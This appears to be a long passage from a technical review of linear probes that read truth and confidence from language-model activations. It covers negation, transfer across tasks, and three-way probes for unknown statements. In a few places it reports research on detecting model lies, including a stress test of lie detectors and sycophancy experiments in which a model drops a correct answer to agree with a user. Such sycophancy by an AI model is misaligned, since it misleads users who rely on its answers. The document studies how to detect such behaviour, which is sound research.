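A positive score means "true". The probe gives the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it classifies the statement as false. It also classifies the false statement "Paris is not in France" as true. The affirmative training data could not have revealed this problem, because w = (1, 2) separates the true and false statements in that data perfectly, and by a wider margin than t_G alone.

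Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this problem. The mean of the two true activations is then (1, 0) and the mean of the two false ones is (−1, 0). The t_P parts cancel, so the difference of means points along t_G.

How badly an affirmative-only probe does depends on the lengths of the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the probe's score for a true negated statement is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. The verdicts are therefore reversed when t_P is longer, at chance when the lengths are equal, and correct when t_G is longer. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and the cosine similarity between them is

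(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

This is 0 when the lengths are equal, which would explain the nearly perpendicular lines that Marks and Tegmark saw at layer 12.

Vicidomini tested the model on Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in all four forms. A direction trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. By the formula above, t_P would then be about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

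Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which the true-minus-false differences vary most, without specifying which pairs contained "not". That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P but only 0.157 with t_G. A method that looks for the most prominent difference between true and false statements can therefore find the wrong direction, even when its data includes negation.

### Training with TTPD

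Bürger and colleagues' own classifier is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set out its steps:

1. Collect activations for affirmative and negated statements, with a truth label and a polarity label for each, and subtract the mean activation.
2. Use least squares and the truth labels to find the general truth direction.
3. Use logistic regression and the polarity labels to find a polarity direction, which separates affirmative statements from negated ones.
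4. Project each activation onto the two directions, which reduces it to two numbers.
5. Combine these two numbers into a single probability that the statement is true.

The polarity direction in step 3 is easily confused with t_P. The activations for "Paris is not in Japan" and "Paris is not in France" have the same position along the polarity direction, which depends on p, but different positions along t_P, which depends on τp. Since the last step adds up weighted coordinates, the polarity coordinate can move the cut-off between "true" and "false" for negated statements, but it can't reverse the meaning of the truth coordinate. No reversal is needed, because truth shifts activations along t_G in the same direction for affirmative and negated statements.

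Bürger and colleagues report that the trained classifier was right 93.8% of the time when distinguishing a model's lies from its honest answers in 52 realistic scenarios, which are much less tidy than the training sentences.

The truth subspace has two dimensions, but the second is grammatical. The coordinate along t_P depends only on whether the statement is true and whether it contains a negation, so it carries no information about confidence. TTPD also returns a single probability rather than the several quantities this report is concerned with. The subspace model requires τ to be +1 or −1, so it has no value for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where the language model has no information either way. Measuring confidence would require a third direction, or at least a τ that could shrink towards 0, and the subspace model has neither.

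### How the two directions vary with depth and model size

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, but they analysed only one layer in each. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. The probes classified both kinds of statement well only in the middle layers.

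They then measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7 it was about 38% for t_P and 10% for t_G. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, it was about 33% for each. By layer 16 t_G explained more, and t_P's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the language model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions. The simple model still applies before layer 12, where t_P is longer, and after it, where t_G is longer. Training a probe on a later layer may reduce the problem, but including negated statements is safer because it doesn't depend on finding the right layer.

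Larger models also seem to do better. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics where the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama 2 13B onwards, Bao and colleagues got almost the same results with all four kinds of probe. They therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis, arguing that the probing method was good enough and that the inconsistency was inside the language models, since only more capable models have a consistent truth direction.

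The results support a narrower conclusion, because a probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones when t_G is longer than t_P. The test therefore compares the two lengths and doesn't show whether t_G exists. Qwen2.5-1.5B would have failed it badly, with an AUROC of 0.079, yet it has a general direction that scores 0.954. It is more likely that t_G becomes dominant in more capable models than that weaker models lack it. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model, chosen using the ratio R. In Llama 2 7B, R had a clear peak for only one of the six topics, so the chosen layer may have been a poor one for the other five.

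### Whether the general direction is a single feature

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) found an early sign that truth might take up more than one direction. It trained a linear probe on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It then trained a second probe on the same data, forcing its direction to be perpendicular to the first. The paper reports that the second probe still beat chance and concludes that truth lies in a subspace, not just along one direction.

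This is only weak evidence for a second truth feature. If there were one truth direction and the first probe had found it slightly inaccurately, part of that direction would be perpendicular to the first probe, and a second probe could pick it up. The result also doesn't identify what the extra direction represents. The experiments with negation are more convincing because they predict when a probe's classifications will reverse.

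A reader of Bürger and colleagues' work objected that t_G, too, might be a mixture of other features and not something the model represents separately. One of these features might be positive for true English sentences and false French ones. It would be indistinguishable from truth on English training data, just as t_P is on affirmative data, but a probe that relied on it would label true French sentences false and false ones true.

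The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out, since nobody can test every possible change in the data. As evidence against it, they reported that t_G, learned from simple statements ending in a full stop, still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies and other final tokens such as an exclamation mark. Each test makes some mixtures less likely, but none rules out a feature that all the test data shares.

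*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, suggests that the worry was justified for truth probes in general. The researchers had three language models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The paper calls for training data in which truth varies independently of the features that usually accompany it. Adding negated statements does this for one such feature.

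Two directions may also be too few to describe all of the structure. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2 that together encode truth and polarity. One of them separates statements by whether the claim would be true with any "not" removed. The t_P coordinate captures the same distinction, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τp = +1. This distinction also fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that the second feature is something like association.

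### How a truth direction could arise in training

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model also makes it possible to trace step by step how a truth direction forms. It reads short sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the model has learned all the facts and there are very many possible attributes, checking whether the first attribute is correct improves its prediction of the second by the entropy of ρ. The improvement is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

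The toy model first memorises which attribute belongs to each subject, which takes only a few training steps, and much later begins to separate true sequences from false ones. Its single layer does this by adding the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracting the one it has just read. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges whatever remains in the shorter one, so its next prediction after a true pair is more concentrated on the stored attribute. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate the toy model's true and false pairs, which Ravfogel and colleagues prove would be impossible without it.

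It is less clear whether real text provides the same incentive. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice as high, at 0.09%. However, such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so some of the "false" events probably come from accurate sentences about things that did not happen.

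The toy model has no word for "not". Its signal depends on whether an attribute matches the stored one, and such a signal would be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It therefore resembles the coordinate along t_P more than the one along t_G. To determine whether a negated sentence is true, a real model would have to combine the match with the negation, which takes further computation. That would fit the order Poulis and colleagues observed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_P dominates in the early layers and t_G dominates in later ones.

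## Testing the truth direction on other subjects and tasks

Negation is only one way new data can differ from a probe's training data. Someone who trains a probe on sentences about cities may want to use it on medical claims, sums, or answers a model gave to please a user. Researchers test this kind of transfer by training a probe on one dataset and measuring its AUROC on another. If probes transferred reliably, a few thousand easy labels would be enough for every subject. Otherwise, each subject needs its own labels, and it is doubtful that a single truth direction exists.

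The results conflict, partly because some studies, such as Marks and Tegmark's, use truth labels, while many later ones use correctness labels. A direction could transfer well with one kind of label and badly with the other.

Transfer can also succeed or fail because of wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without access to the model, and tested them on the same new datasets as the published probes. It reports that the probes transferred substantially better than these classifiers, but not on every pair of datasets. A word classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true sentences. The published probe did hardly better in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it got 7% of them right, though it got 55% right in the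 70-billion-parameter version.

### The case against a single direction

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that one truth direction works across tasks. The researchers asked three open models questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers trained one linear probe per dataset to predict the grades. Probes transferred among the datasets that mainly test recall of general facts, but transferred poorly to and from the biology and arithmetic datasets.

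Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of the probes for the other six datasets also did worse, even with weights chosen using labels from the seventh. So did a classifier with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose between them.

They also worked out how this would affect a user who wants at most 30% of wrong answers to pass as right on an unseen task. With the default threshold, 34% passed on average, and in the worst fifth of cases at least 69% did. A more cautious way of setting the threshold, designed for several tasks, cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the default.

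Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by reading activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer, but they also found that generalisation is "skill-specific". In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes failed when the questions came from a different collection, but that the truth direction largely survived a change of register (style of language).

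These failures are good evidence that a probe trained on one task can be useless on another. Azizian and colleagues' geometric explanation is less convincing. They call the directions for different tasks nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) because most pairs have a cosine similarity below 0.5. But the activations in their main experiment have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 would be a considerable overlap.

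Their other geometric argument is that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, whereas they would expect overlapping directions to interfere with each other in the sum. But the result fits a shared direction as well as it fits perpendicular ones, because directions that point the same way reinforce each other when added, and only opposed directions cancel. The sparse probes, which the researchers trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, are somewhat better evidence, since most pairs had less than 15% of their remaining entries in common.

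### Harder statements and different prompts

Changing the dataset usually changes the subject, format and difficulty together. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their simplest statements are about which country a single city is in. Harder ones begin with a claim such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list.

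A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated true from false almost perfectly when the list had two cities. But checking such a sentence doesn't require counting, only asking whether both cities are in Germany. The score dropped with three cities and changed little more with four or five. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82 on new five-city lists, while one trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on them. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

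Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions break down when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. They argue that the model can do the counting task because a probe trained on that task reaches 0.82. But that score leaves room for many mistakes, and they did not measure how often the model itself answers correctly. If it often miscounts, its activations may clearly encode a wrong judgement, which scoring against the truth labels would count as the probe's error. They also acknowledge that their harder sentences are longer.

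The prompt also affects the truth direction. In another experiment, the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the end. For simple facts, the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one from bare statements. In control experiments, changing the colon to a full stop made little difference, but removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright.") combined with "Answer:" also changed the direction, though by less than a request to judge the statement. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation when the model is about to reply.

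Asking the model for a judgement can itself improve transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained only the statement. They averaged 0.96 when the prompt also asked for a judgement of truth or correctness, and control prompts did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mostly between other pairs of tasks, so the effect on a given pair depends on the model. A probe trained on one prompt format should at least be tested again before anyone uses it with another.

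### Directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think that both sides of the dispute are partly right. On their view, some directions in a model's activations separate true from false in every domain, some in several domains, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these, and will transfer to other domains if the general directions dominate but not if the narrow ones do.

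To test this, they assembled statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information," with the verdict "This is not wrong." |

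They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using layer 33 activations averaged over the tokens in the model's response. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. This is more impressive than transfer between topics because the types differ in what makes a statement true, such as a novel for claims about Frodo or a definition for claims about triangles. But all five types consist of short, mostly familiar claims, so the result doesn't contradict Poulis and colleagues' finding about harder tasks.

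The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user. The comparison cases used the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

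These labels record whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which a truth probe may have no reason to track. The researchers also ran a version with only the questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that every sycophantic answer was false and every honest one true. The results were much the same, so the probe was failing to detect false answers.

The training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant seems to explain part of the failure. Probes trained on the four types other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly. Chat training can't be the whole explanation, because even 0.74 is too low for a dependable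 detector. The science questions are also harder than the probes' training statements, which may also contribute.

The other failure involved the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label a false statement as honest and a true one as a lie, which they call expectation-inverted lying. On this dataset, a probe would score near 0 if it measured only whether statements match the world, and near 1 if it measured whether the model was meeting the user's expectation. The probes scored about 0.55, so they did neither consistently. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it carried some information about literal truth, with the sign reversed.

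When the researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probes. They take this as evidence that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. But the joint probe has to give "Paris is in France" a high score in an ordinary prompt and a low score after the instruction to pretend. Because the statement is true in both cases, the probe's direction can't be a truth direction in the strict sense, and is closer to a direction for honesty under the given instructions.

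### Comparing directions by their scores

Ying and colleagues also explain why near-perpendicular probes can transfer. The ordinary cosine between their probes was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. Their activations have 8,192 entries, but nearly all of the variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions, so differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions lower their cosine but barely affect their scores.

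Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 9 and 1, and the two probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine between the probes is (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0. In the weighted cosine, the numerator is 9 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 8 and the denominator is √(9 + 1) × √(9 + 1) = 10, which gives 0.8. The two probes' scores largely agree because both depend mainly on the first entry, which has most of the variance. The probes differ only in the sign they give the second entry.

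Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They compared each probe's AUROC on the second dataset with its weighted cosine to a probe trained on that dataset. In a linear fit, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and transfer, which corresponds to an R² of 0.35.

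A relationship this tight is less surprising once one sees that the weighted cosine is a correlation between scores. If a probe's scores closely follow those of a good probe, it must rank the statements well too. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out the mathematics. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the groups are of equal size, the scores follow bell curves and the target's own probe separates the groups very well, then

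AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a weighted cosine of 0.45, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten out as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A weighted cosine of 0.8, as in the example, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97.

The same paper reported an R² above 0.93 across three models, several layers, and datasets on other subjects, such as gender. The fit was worse, at 0.79, for difference-of-means probes. One also can't use the measure to predict whether a probe will work on a new subject, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that subject, and with those labels one could measure the AUROC directly.

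Its main use is deciding whether two directions measure the same thing. Azizian and colleagues' transfer failures still stand, but we can infer little about the cause from their low cosines. Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, but we can infer little from that either, because the two probes' scores could still be strongly correlated.

### When training on several datasets helps

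A probe can work on every dataset it was trained on even if the model has no general truth feature. Suppose true and false statements have activations (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) when they are about cities, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) when they are about chemistry, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) when they are about sport. These are three unrelated features. A probe trained on cities and chemistry would learn the weights (1, 1, 0) and classify both subjects perfectly, but it would give every statement about sport a score of 0.

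A better test is to leave one dataset out of training and test the probe on it. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its general direction could be a sum of narrow ones. They mention this possibility, partly because the general direction did not steer the model towards correct answers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did leave datasets out of training. They gave models questions, each followed by a correct or incorrect answer from the dataset, and trained probes on the last token. One dataset, TruthfulQA, has questions that invite common misconceptions. The other three cover school science, common sense and fact-checking. The table gives AUROCs for six of the eight models tested. Its two right-hand columns show averages over the other three datasets.

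| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the others | Trained on several datasets, tested on one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Probes trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on other datasets, with averages from 0.39 to 0.66 across the eight models. Joint training raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models. It barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which are the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), so either difference could be the reason.

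This is better evidence for a shared direction than the joint probe of Ying and colleagues, because it used no labels from the target dataset. It also seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues, whose probes did badly on the task left out of training. The experiments differ in at least two ways. Azizian and colleagues included biology and arithmetic, and they scored answers the models had written themselves. A model's own mistakes are presumably answers it finds plausible, which may make them harder to detect than wrong answers taken from a dataset. Neither paper varies these factors separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

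TruthfulQA may also be an unusually bad dataset to train on alone. Its wrong answers are often the popular ones, so a probe could learn to favour unpopular answers, which would make it less accurate on other datasets. Cho and colleagues tested probes on HaluEval, a set of real and invented answers to questions about a passage. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The researchers report a cosine of only 0.08 in absolute value between the two directions and call them essentially orthogonal. But a score of 0.18 means the TruthfulQA probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round, which the ordinary cosine doesn't show.

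### Which choices improve a probe

Studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to know whether a better result comes from the probe, the activations or the labels. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time, using 19 types of probe input, seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They call their probes uncertainty estimators, but the probes predict correctness, as most such probes do.

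On familiar data, simple linear probes on raw activations or on attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) were hard to beat. Small neural networks improved results on the weaker inputs but added little on the strong ones, and they generally made transfer worse. Probes reached a useful level of performance with about 128 to 256 labelled examples, and further examples brought only modest gains.

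Probes did best when another language model judged whether the training answers were correct, and worse when the labels came from counting words shared with a reference answer. Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation before its answer generally made the probes worse, although the answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly restored the probes' performance. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about correctness.

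Transfer was weak here too, especially between formats such as open questions and multiple choice. Raw activations lost much of their advantage, while compressed inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens, held up better. The researchers then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best of these probes did about as well as methods that need no training, but their performance was modest and, for some subjects, close to chance. A few hundred labels are enough to build a good probe for one kind of data, but using it on another kind will probably require some more.

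### Why several dimensions are not several readings

If truth takes up more than one dimension, one of the extra dimensions may already measure confidence, and Cho and colleagues' results might seem to support this. They tested how many dimensions are needed to separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their method, partial least squares, looks for directions along which the activations vary together with the label. They then trained probes on the activations' coordinates along the first 1, 2, 3 or more of these directions, up to 32.

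All 11 models did best with 2 to 8 dimensions, but this raised AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.07 over a single dimension. In GPT-2, AUROC rose from 0.72 with one dimension to 0.76 with three, then fell to 0.62 with 32 because the extra dimensions mostly added noise. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.93 with one dimension, 0.95 with two and still 0.94 with 32.

A probe could do best with several dimensions even if the model has only one truth feature and some correlated noise. With a yes-no label, the first direction that partial least squares finds is the difference of means, apart from any rescaling of the entries. Further directions can help by cancelling features that are unrelated to truth but overlap with the first direction. Logistic regression does much the same when it adjusts its weights.

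Cho and colleagues also stress that the data fix the subspace's axes only up to rotation. Suppose an activation has coordinates (3, 1) in a two-dimensional subspace and a probe uses the weights (1, 0), which gives a score of 3. If we turn the axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (1.41, 2.83) and the weights (0.71, 0.71), but the score is still 3. Both pairs of axes describe the same subspace and give the same scores. The labels give us no basis for calling one axis "truth" and the other "confidence", so the individual axes have no meaning of their own. Another team had earlier reported that three mechanisms regulate a model's confidence, and three is within the range of 2 to 8, but Cho and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence.

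Their own use of the word "confidence" could mislead here, since it refers to the model's internal representation of correctness. They compute it from the distances d_c and d_i between an activation and the average activations for correct and incorrect answers:

conf = e^(−d_c) / (e^(−d_c) + e^(−d_i))

This simple rule worked about as well as a trained probe. But an activation at a distance of 1 from both averages gets a score of 0.5, and so does one at a distance of 10. The score therefore doesn't show that the second activation is unlike anything in the training data.

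Bürger and colleagues could interpret their second direction because they had labelled every statement as affirmative or negated. Cho and colleagues labelled answers only as correct or incorrect, so they can't tell which part of the subspace, if any, represents how much the model knows. To find out, they would need to label statements for knowledge as well as truth, and include some that the model knows nothing about.

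## Adding a third outcome for statements the model does not know

A linear probe divides the space of activations into "true" and "false" at the boundary where w·h + b is zero. The sigmoid gives "true" a probability p and "false" the remaining 1 − p, so lowering one raises the other. A statement about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," gets a probability near 0.5 only if its activation happens to lie near the boundary, and training the probe on known facts does nothing to make that happen.

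A probe can even give an unknown statement a more confident score than a known fact. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. The second entry is close to 0 for both, and 6 for statements with invented names. The second weight then has almost no effect on training accuracy, so it could end up at 0.5 by accident. With w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, a true statement has a total of 2 and a score of 0.88. A statement about Staakess, with entries 0 and 6, has a total of 3 and a score of 0.95.

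### An early probe with an "uncertain" class

The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues makes the problem worse, because its two penalties push the probe towards a firm verdict on every pair. They add up to 0.25 when both statements score 0.5, and to 0 when one statement scores 1 and the other 0, regardless of which one scores 1. An arbitrary verdict therefore gets a lower penalty than no verdict, even when the model knows nothing about either statement.

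*Does It Know?* (2023) added a third class to the method. Its probe, UCCS (Uncertainty-detecting Contrast-Consistent Search), learns from unlabelled text to classify statements as true, false or uncertain. Excluding the statements it classified as uncertain improved its accuracy on the rest across a range of models and tasks.

That makes the class useful, but it doesn't show what the class measures. Dropping the least certain predictions improves accuracy with almost any sensible confidence score, even one that reflects a weakness of the probe rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The paper also introduced a better kind of test data in TYMES, a small dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. If the events are all later than a model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned the statements from its training text, though it may be able to guess some of them. Unlike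 statements about Staakess, most of these statements presumably mention familiar people and places.

### How sAwMIL works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three outcomes by how much support a statement φ and its denial ¬φ have in the model's knowledge K:

- True: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Here ζ and ξ are thresholds between 0 and 1. The notation is a little misleading, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial ordinarily add up to 1, and the paper rejects that assumption. "Support" has to mean something more like the counts of evidence in the Pluto example, which can be low for both the claim and its denial, or high for both.

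Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), also changes where the probe reads. Instead of using only the last token's activation, it takes those of all tokens and learns which ones matter. For this purpose the researchers split each sentence into the part before the claim is complete ("The city of Riga is in") and the part that completes it ("Latvia"), since no truth value exists until the second part arrives. Training the "is-true" probe then takes three stages:

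1. Treat each statement's tokens as a bag with a single label, "true" or "not true". Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, so that the most informative tokens of the true statements fall on one side and all other tokens on the other.
2. Score every token in the true statements with this classifier. Relabel a token as positive if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the completing part of the sentence. Relabel all remaining tokens as negative.
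3. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The same procedure gives an "is-false" and an "is-neither" probe, each trained to separate one class from the other two. A softmax then turns the three raw scores g_k into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k = α_k g_k + β_k

The constants α_k and β_k put the three probes on a common scale. Finally, conformal prediction lets the probe abstain when the evidence doesn't single out one class.

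### Cities, medicines and words

The researchers built three datasets for the probe, each with roughly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
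| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The researchers invented city names by counting how often each three-letter sequence follows another in real city names, then sampling new names with the same statistics. Of 500 generated names, 310 had no match in a geographical database. For 219 of those, a web search also found no real city with the same or nearly the same spelling. The researchers used the same kind of generator to invent countries, drugs, diseases and nouns.

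The researchers tested the probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of the probes were two-way, including the difference of means and TTPD. The researchers let these abstain and counted every abstention as "neither". Even so, the two-way probes often confidently labelled "neither" statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the difference-of-means probe at layer 13 separated true from false statements about cities well, but it also confidently labelled most of the "neither" statements true or false.

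Asking the models directly didn't work well either. When given a multiple-choice question about each statement, models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, overused "false".

The three-way probes did much better, partly because they trained on "neither" statements and the two-way probes did not. A fairer comparison is between sAwMIL and a three-way support vector machine that has the same labels but trains only on the last token. sAwMIL did better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, but both probes were scoring every token in the sentence, which the support vector machine had not trained to do. When they scored only the last token, they did about equally well on the dataset they had trained on, though sAwMIL transferred better to other datasets. So most of the gain on familiar data seems to come from the third label. Reading all the tokens helps mainly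 when nobody has marked where a claim ends, as in ordinary text.

### What separate true and false scores add

The separate is-true and is-false probes can in principle report an outcome that no two-way probe can. The scores in this example are invented. A probe accepts a statement if its score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. The last column shows what a two-way probe would report if it used only the difference between the two scores.

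| Statement | Is-true | Is-false | Reading | sigmoid(true − false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Denver is in the United States. | 3 | −3 | Known and true | 0.998 |
| The city of Denver is in Vietnam. | −3 | 3 | Known and false | 0.002 |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | −3 | −3 | No information | 0.5 |
| Pluto is a planet. | 3 | 3 | Conflict | 0.5 |

Staakess and Pluto get the same single score, but their pairs of scores are as different as they could be. Evidence counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) differ in the same way. The Pluto case also fits paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make every other statement provable, so a reasoner can accept evidence on both sides and keep reasoning. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a language model's judgements into such a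 logic so that formal reasoning could use the model's knowledge despite its inconsistencies.

sAwMIL's softmax throws some of this away. Suppose the is-neither probe scores Staakess 2 and Pluto 1, and that α_k = 1 and β_k = 0 throughout. The probabilities for true, false and neither are then about (0.01, 0.01, 0.99) for Staakess and (0.47, 0.47, 0.06) for Pluto, so the two remain distinct. But a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. If all three probes reject a statement, with scores of −1, −1 and −3, the result is again (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). A statement with strong support on both sides becomes indistinguishable from one that resembles nothing in the training data. Anyone who wants to detect conflict should keep the three raw scores.

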